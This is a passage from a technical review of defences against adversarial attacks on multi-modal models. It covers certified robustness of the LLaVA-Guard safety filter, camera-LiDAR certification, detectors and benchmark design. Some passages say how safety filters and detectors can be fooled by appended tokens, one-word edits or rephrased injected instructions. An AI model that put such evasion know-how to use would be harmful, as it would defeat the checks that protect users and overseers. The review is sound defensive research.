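Certifying the two modalities separately is not enough, because an image attack and a text attack that can each lower the share from 0.9 to 0.6 might together push it below 0.5. Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case for both attacks together. For each noisy text-image pair, they divide its likelihood under the attacked input by its likelihood under the clean one. This ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's. In the worst case, the model gives the correct label only to the pairs with the lowest ratios, those the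 attack makes rarer. A single threshold on the product then gives the guaranteed share.

They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a filter that labels a text and an image together as safe or unsafe, using 400 hateful memes whose text and image are each harmless alone. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text and change the image slightly. With three added tokens and an image change of length 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%. With five or more added tokens, the method could certify almost none of the memes.

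On the 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the certified image change had an average length of 3.76 with one added token. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that length would cover a change of about 2.5/255 to every value. The usual test budget of 8/255 corresponds to a length of 12.2.

These figures also depend on an unusually low threshold. The filter outputs "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of its predictions are "unsafe", so one in 10,000 is enough. In the formula for images, with $\sigma=1$ and half the predictions "unsafe", this threshold gives a certified change of 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give zero. Delattre and colleagues checked that image noise alone doesn't cause "unsafe" predictions, but they don't report how many harmless memes the filter flags when it also replaces tokens.

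If the attacker can edit any token instead of only adding some at the end, the average certified number of edits drops to 0.33. Better mathematics can't do much about this, because a single word can change what a meme means. In one meme, the caption reads "Look how many people love you", and replacing "love" with "hate" can change the filter's decision. A filter guaranteed to give the same answer after any one-word edit would therefore sometimes be wrong.

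Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's approach on about 100 of the memes, and it certified none. With half of the text and image visible, only 12% of predictions were "unsafe" on average. The harm depends on particular words and parts of the picture, and a random subset often loses one or the other. The comparison seems to have used a stricter threshold for MMCert, because an average of 12% is far above 0.0046%. But a lower threshold would probably not have changed much, because when half the elements are visible, one changed element can affect half the votes, more than the 12% available. The same problem occurs at every other proportion they tested. MMCert needs evidence that is spread over many elements, as it is in a picture of a road.

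The default version of the new method makes 10,000 predictions per input and takes about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A faster version takes 44 seconds, but its guarantee covers only smaller changes to the input.

The filter has only two possible outputs, which makes voting easy. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend certification to models that answer in free text by first sorting the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The guarantee then depends on a known upper limit on the sorter's error rate. They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss. The certificate covers the class of the answer but not its wording. Jain and colleagues still describe certifying a whole chatbot, from fusion to the finished text, as challenging.

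### Turning and moving a real object

A limit on pixel changes is a poor measure of what an attacker can do on a road. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies a camera-LiDAR system against every angle or distance, within a given range, at which the car ahead might stand. Turning the car changes the data from both sensors, often by a large amount, but a single number, the angle, describes the whole change.

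COMMIT divides the range into small steps, such as 600 steps of 0.1° between −30° and 30°. At each step it adds noise to the image and the LiDAR points 1,000 times and records the model's outputs. The smoothed system outputs their median. To cover the angles between two steps, COMMIT measures how far the sensor data can move, $M_x$ for the image and $M_p$ for the points. If the noise has standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$, the median at any angle in between is at least as high as the lowest $\underline q$-quantile found at the steps, where

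$$\underline q=\Phi(-\rho)\quad\text{and}\quad \rho=\sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2+(M_p/\sigma_p)^2}\,.$$

Smaller steps bring $\underline q$ closer to the median, 0.5, and tighten the guarantee.

Huang and colleagues tested four models on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, 62 for each type of movement. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the model is certified to find the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, or to draw a box whose IoU with the true one is above 0.5.

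| Model | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: found | Turned: accurate box | Moved from 10 to 15 m: found | Moved: accurate box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion models are more robust than models with one sensor. This is true of CLOCs in three of the four columns, but FocalsConv did no better than the LiDAR model in three of them. The researchers suspect FocalsConv relies heavily on the image. The way a model combines its sensors evidently matters more than having two.

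The proof assumes that within a tiny step, the sensor data change most at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. The proof also covers only the tested scenes and movements, so it does not cover the frustum attack, for example.

COMMIT and MMCert both appeared in early 2024, and each claims to be the first certified defence of its kind. Li and colleagues credit MMCert as the first for multi-modal models in general. But Yang, Wei and colleagues, whose bound on single-modality attacks appeared earlier, had published a training method based on that bound the month before MMCert.

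### Certified detection

A detector can also have a certificate, which can protect against either missed attacks or false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that the system refuses every adversarial example within a Euclidean budget, but it also refuses some clean inputs. An older framework, CTT, guarantees that every input it flags is adversarial, but it misses some attacks. CrossCert, from 2024, extends this kind of one-sided guarantee to adversarial patches. If attacks are as rare as one input in 10,000, a guarantee against false alarms may be more useful, because without it nearly all alarms are false.

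A margin-based guarantee compares the top label's lead with the most an attack could change that lead. Suppose the classifier's top label leads by 3 points, and a change within the budget can alter that lead by at most 2. Then every image within the budget gets the same label, including the clean original, so the system can safely answer. If the lead is only 1.5 points, an attack might have changed the label, so the system refuses to answer.

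The same reasoning could turn MMCert into a certified multi-modal detector. The system would answer only if the vote on the input it receives meets the margin condition, and refuse otherwise. Apart from the small statistical error, no attack within the budget could change its answer without triggering a refusal. On RAVDESS, with a budget of eight changes, it would correctly label only a little over 40% of clean clips and refuse or mislabel the rest.

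Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, offer a proof for a detector that compares an image's vector with those of the classes using two measures of similarity. One is sensitive to faint changes spread over the whole vector, and the other to large changes in a few places. The detector raises an alarm if the two measures indicate different classes. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and both measures use the same encoder, so the detector does not compare modalities.

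No detector that compares modalities appears to have a published certificate. But the rule from the earlier example of a speaker saying "yes" or "no" would give a guarantee against single-source attacks without noise or voting. Under that rule, two separate models each label one modality, and the system answers only if they agree. The guarantee would not be perfect, because real models also mislabel some clean inputs. If each model mislabels 5% of them, an attacker who can choose which modality to change could cause wrong answers on at most 10% of inputs. The system would also often refuse to answer if either modality alone is a poor guide to the correct label.

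## Why so few detectors have been published

Ma and colleagues called research on multi-modal detection "very limited" in 2019, when they introduced the lip-synchrony check. Survey authors have since described a similar shortage, but few of them discuss detectors separately from other defences.

### What the surveys count

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list the scarcity of defences for multi-modal models as an open problem. They worry that a defence designed for one modality will not generalise to several, and that the few existing multi-modal defences will fail against new attacks.

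Two years later, Jiang and colleagues found "significant imbalances" between attacks and defences for multi-modal language models, in both the number of studies and the variety of methods. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) called the defence literature "very fragmented" and left a proper treatment to a later survey. Alotaibi and Ahmed reported in 2026 that attacks based on diffusion models were multiplying while defences remained few.

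The table counts the works in four of these surveys. A defence counts as a detector if it flags individual inputs that someone has perturbed to fool a trained model. Filters for harmful answers, injected instructions or poisoned training data don't count. A work that appears under two headings counts once.

| Survey | Works on attacks or vulnerabilities | Works on defences | Detectors | Detectors that compare modalities |
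|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Outside its scope | No total | 20 | 0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | No total | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Jain and colleagues, 2026 | 65 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Wu and colleagues cover image classification, so all 20 of their detectors examine only images. Jain and colleagues set out to survey attacks, and they include only peer-reviewed work on models built around a language model, which excludes the lip-synchrony check. Alotaibi and Ahmed include only papers in which diffusion is central, and they don't count the purifiers that protect image classifiers, although 18 of their 32 attack papers target such classifiers. Their eight-to-one ratio of attack papers to defence papers therefore overstates the imbalance.

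Only eight of the 23 defence works in the survey by Jain and colleagues deal with small perturbations. Another eleven deal with jailbreaks, injected instructions or agents that use tools, and four with poisoned training data. Of the eight, four train the model to resist perturbations, three certify its resistance, and one is feature squeezing, a 2018 detector that compares a model's predictions before and after it simplifies the input, for example by reducing the number of colours.

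Li and colleagues write in their survey of robots and vehicles that defences use the redundancy between modalities to "detect or mitigate" attacks. But the four works they cite for this use training, certification or cleaning, and none of them detects attacks.

### Detectors published since 2019

The next table counts the detectors named in the preceding sections, sorted into two groups. Detectors in the first group compare what two or more separately supplied modalities indicate. Those in the second look for perturbed images, either with the help of a model that links images and text or to protect such a model. The table omits checks that use only a LiDAR or only a camera, as well as detectors of forged media. The list does not come from a systematic search, so the real numbers are probably higher.

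| Years | Compare modalities | Check the image |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Lip synchrony, MATCH, LIFE, odd-one-out network | None |
| 2023–2024 | None | Multi-Shield, PIP, MirrorCheck |
| 2025–2026 | FlowGuard | GAD-VLP, GeoDetect, response profiles, TTP, VALD, the detector of Krakover and colleagues |

Research on detection has increased, with at least ten new detectors since 2024. Nine check only the image, and the tenth, Yeon and colleagues' FlowGuard, checks for harmful content. Little seems to have changed since 2022 for models that fuse sensors or recordings.

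### Possible explanations

Six explanations seem plausible. Most rest on well-established facts, but it is not well established that these facts have limited the number of published detectors. The last column of the table rates the evidence that they have.

| Explanation | What is established | Evidence that it reduced the number of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors lost credibility | Many failed against adaptive attacks | Indirect |
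| There is no shared benchmark | Survey authors report inconsistent tests | Indirect |
| Each detector is tied to one pair of modalities | Most designs need a network trained for that pair | Conjecture |
| Adaptive multi-source tests cost too much | Such tests are missing | Conjecture |
| Attention moved to harmful content | About half of recent defence work in one survey concerns it or related attacks | Indirect |
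| Similar work has other names | Several neighbouring fields use consistency | Documented |

#### Lost credibility

Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, which gave researchers good reason to choose another subject. Jain and colleagues expect preprocessing defences, in which they include feature squeezing, to give only partial protection against an adaptive attacker. They describe adversarial training as more robust but more resource-intensive. They also report that attackers can often evade detectors of injected instructions by rephrasing the instruction or spreading it over several steps.

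None of the survey authors says that researchers abandoned multi-modal detection for this reason. The failures mostly involved detectors for image classifiers, yet researchers kept publishing those, and Tramèr found 14 to examine in 2021. Lost credibility may have made detection less attractive in general, but it doesn't explain why multi-modal detectors are so much rarer than detectors for images.

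#### No shared benchmark

Jiang and colleagues say the lack of a standard test hinders progress. Researchers try their attacks on different models and measure success differently, and defences mostly address the robustness of one modality at a time. Kapoor and colleagues add that code for published attacks is scattered, and that two toolkits meant to collect it, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, have not kept up with new attacks.

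Even the much larger literature on harmful content has no agreed test. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe four benchmarks for models that take images and text, none of which dominates. The papers they surveyed also use three different methods to decide whether an attack succeeded: looking for refusal phrases, using a trained classifier, or asking another model to judge. The same attack can have a much higher success rate under one method than under another.

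Developers of multi-modal detectors have even less in common. Ma and colleagues used BBC clips and set limits on attack size in units of sound amplitude, while the MATCH team used hospital records and counted changed words. Researchers can't compare a new detector with either without rebuilding most of the experiment, which probably discourages some of them. But benchmarks tend to appear once several groups are working on the same problem, so the lack of a shared benchmark may be as much a result of the small number of detectors as a cause.

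#### Tied to one pair

SyncNet checks whether speech matches lip movements, but it can't process LiDAR scans. With $k$ modalities there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so a system with five would need up to ten such networks, each with its own training data. This makes detectors hard to reuse, but it less clearly reduces the number of papers, since each new pair could also be the subject of a new paper.

Models that place several modalities in a common vector space might remove the need for a separate network for each pair of modalities, because the same similarity measure would work for all of them. But these spaces can also be attacked. "Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings" describes an attack that alters an image or sound so that its vector lies close to that of an unrelated concept in another modality. A photograph of a dog could then match the text "fire hydrant". If the attacker also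 controls the text, or can guess it, the altered input and the text will pass a similarity check.

*Breaking the Illusion* (2025) presents a defence against such attacks that cleans inputs rather than detecting adversarial ones. The defence needs no additional training. It uses generative models and a consensus among their outputs to restore the match between modalities, and it substantially reduced the attacks' success.

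#### The cost of testing

An adaptive test must cover more cases when several modalities can be attacked. In a hypothetical example, a model has three modalities and is tested on 1,000 inputs with a 100-step attack. A standard test that attacks one modality at a time, with three budgets, needs 9 runs. An adaptive test would cover all seven combinations of attacked modalities, the same three budgets and perhaps five settings for how strongly the attack tries to avoid detection, which makes $7\times3\times5=105$ runs. At 20 steps a second on one processor, the standard test takes about half a day and the adaptive test about six days.

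Most laboratories can spare six days, although large chatbots and slow detectors such as VALD would take far longer. The researcher's time is probably the greater obstacle, because each detector needs an attack designed for it. The lip-synchrony check would have needed little of this work, because Ma and colleagues had already attacked sound and picture together and needed only to add the detector's score.

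Researchers have few published attacks to reuse. Jiang and colleagues note that most attacks change one modality at a time and that researchers have hardly explored how perturbations in different modalities interact. No source gives cost as a reason for not developing a detector.

#### Harmful content

Researchers who might once have worked on perturbed sensor data may now study jailbreaks. FlowGuard, the one recent detector that compares modalities, fits this pattern. Of the 23 defence works that Jain and colleagues discuss, the 11 on jailbreaks, injected instructions and agents fit it too.

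Their count of attacks gives less support, because it includes almost as many attacks that cause wrong answers as jailbreaks. A single survey also can't show a shift over time, and this one excludes the fusion models that researchers are supposed to have moved away from. Images or video appear in 58 of the survey's 65 works, and audio in only 9. This strong preference for pictures may be one reason the voice-and-lips detector has had so few successors.

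### The same signal under other names

The sixth explanation has the best evidence. Researchers in at least three neighbouring fields look for disagreement between sources of information, but seldom call this multi-modal adversarial detection.

#### Manipulated media

A forged news item may combine a genuine photograph with a false caption, or a genuine caption with a swapped face. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning*, built a detector, CSCL, that finds such forgeries and marks the manipulated parts. It divides the photograph into patches, turns each into a vector $v_i$, and scores how well two patches belong together:

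$$c_{ij}=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}\right).$$

In training, the target score for a pair of patches is 1 if both are genuine or both are forged, and 0 if only one is forged. A pair whose vectors have a cosine of 0.8 gets a score of 0.9, and a pair with a cosine of −0.6 gets 0.2. CSCL treats the caption's words in the same way. It then compares every patch with a summary of the caption and every word with a summary of the photograph, so a gloomy word beside a cheerful scene gets a low score. It applies a threshold directly to these scores to decide which words someone has changed.

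Both comparisons would have trouble detecting an adversarial perturbation. A swapped face comes from a different source than its surroundings and may differ from them in tone or in the traces left by processing. A perturbation usually covers the whole photograph, so there may be no untouched patches to compare with the altered ones. The comparison with the caption depends on visible content, which a perturbation leaves unchanged, so to a person the attacked photograph still fits its caption. CSCL could find a mismatch only if the perturbation also fooled its own image encoder, and an attacker who knows about CSCL would try to prevent that.

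CSCL also learned from labelled examples of swapped and edited faces and texts. Its accuracy on more forgeries of those kinds is weak evidence that it would detect inputs someone has optimised to mislead a model. Results on the forged speech in SyncSpeech, discussed earlier, have the same limitation.

#### Poisoned training pairs

Models such as CLIP learn from huge collections of images and captions. An attacker can add pairs that teach the model a false association, for example by giving every image with a certain mark the same wrong caption. The mismatch between image and caption may reveal the poisoned pair.

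*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses this in a method called CASCADE:

1. Score how well the image and caption of every pair in the collection fit together.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the scores, and use it to sort the pairs into clearly poisoned, clearly harmless and doubtful ones.
3. Test whether each doubtful pair resembles the clearly poisoned ones, using a conformal p-value.

In its usual form, a conformal p-value compares a new case with $n$ reference cases. If $s$ measures how badly the new pair fits the poisoned group and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ do the same for the reference pairs, then

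$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose there are 99 poisoned reference pairs. If 59 of them fit the group at least as badly as the new pair does, $p$ is 0.60 and the new pair looks like a typical member. If only 4 do, $p$ is 0.05 and the new pair probably doesn't belong. The statistical guarantee normally requires the reference pairs and the new poisoned pairs to follow the same distribution. It's uncertain whether they do here, because the first stage selects the clearest cases as references and leaves the less typical ones for testing.

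A detector for a deployed model works under harder conditions than CASCADE, which can use the entire collection to estimate what a normal score is. Discarding 5% of the harmless training pairs also does little damage, while refusing 5% of users' inputs would be a serious nuisance. Poisoners often need the wrong caption because they want the model to learn it, but an attacker who perturbs an image at test time doesn't have to supply a caption.

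#### Sensor spoofing

The LiDAR spoofing detectors described earlier also look for inconsistencies, but many depend on physical limits, such as the number of false points a laser can inject. Those limits don't apply to an attacker who can alter every pixel of a digital image, so success at detecting spoofed cars is little evidence that a similar check would detect PGD attacks.

### How much of the gap is a matter of labels

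Part of the apparent shortage may come from the search terms. Of the papers that introduced the lip-synchrony check, MATCH, the odd-one-out network and FlowGuard, only the one on MATCH would appear in a search for titles that contain some form of "multimodal", "adversarial" and "detect". Ma and colleagues wrote "audiovisual" instead of "multimodal", Yang and colleagues wrote "defending" instead of "detecting", and the title of the FlowGuard paper mentions neither attacks nor detection. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* applies the same idea to two tasks on one image, so its title also lacks "multimodal".

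Searching abstracts would help, since those of the lip-synchrony and FlowGuard papers contain all three terms. But surveys can miss papers too. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their terms for diffusion models with words such as "adversarial", "jailbreak" and "attack", but not "defence", "purification" or "detection". They also followed citations, which would have found some of the papers their keywords missed.

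The objection is right about cross-modal consistency in general, which has a sizeable literature if work on forged media, poisoned data and spoofed sensors is counted. But this work doesn't fill the narrower gap. CSCL and CASCADE were built for other threats, and neither provides a test in which an attacker perturbs the inputs of a deployed fusion model while trying to keep its modalities in agreement.

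### What a shared benchmark would need

A benchmark for these detectors could begin with existing recordings, such as driving scenes with camera and LiDAR data or videos of people talking. It would need several things that current collections of attacked or harmful inputs don't provide together:

- **Paired data with known redundancy.** Each example should contain modalities recorded from the same event. The benchmark should also state how well a model can do the task from each modality alone, because false alarms seem to depend on this, as they did for the odd-one-out network.
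- **Clean inputs that disagree.** Dubbed films, blocked lenses and badly synchronised sensors should all be present. Models can also cause disagreement themselves. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) reviews evidence that they may answer differently when the same content arrives as text, as a picture or as sound. A detector that mistakes this for an attack would raise alarms on perfectly ordinary inputs.
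- **Enough clean inputs to measure rare errors.** If a detector raises no false alarm on $n$ independent inputs, its false positive rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 300 inputs, and under 0.1% takes 3,000. The rate of 0.009% from the earlier example, at which half of all alarms would be real, takes about 33,000. Neighbouring frames of one video are too similar to count as independent.
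- **A budget for each modality.** Budgets should be in natural units, such as pixel levels, metres or changed words, with several sizes for each. Listening and viewing tests could establish which changes people notice, so that a detector doesn't earn a high score on noise that anyone could hear.
- **Attacks on every combination of modalities.** The results should appear separately for each combination, because an average could hide a complete failure when two modalities change together.
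- **Scores that separate the outcomes.** For attacked inputs, these are a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer without an alarm. The last is the one that does harm, and neither an AUC nor a combined robust accuracy reveals it. Detection rates at fixed false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% would make detectors comparable.
- **Single-modality controls.** Every detector should compete with a version that sees only one modality at a time. If the two do equally well, the detector is recognising traces of the attack and the comparison between modalities adds nothing.

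A fixed set of attacked files would not be enough, because an adaptive attack has to account for the particular detector. Developers would have to release the trained model and the detector together, and other people would need time and some incentive to attack them. For each input, the benchmark should record the most damaging result that any attacker achieved within the budgets, and update the scores when somebody finds a better attack. Kapoor and colleagues propose a community-maintained platform for attack code, which could also host these submissions. Someone would have to keep it running, and maintenance of the existing toolkits has fallen behind.
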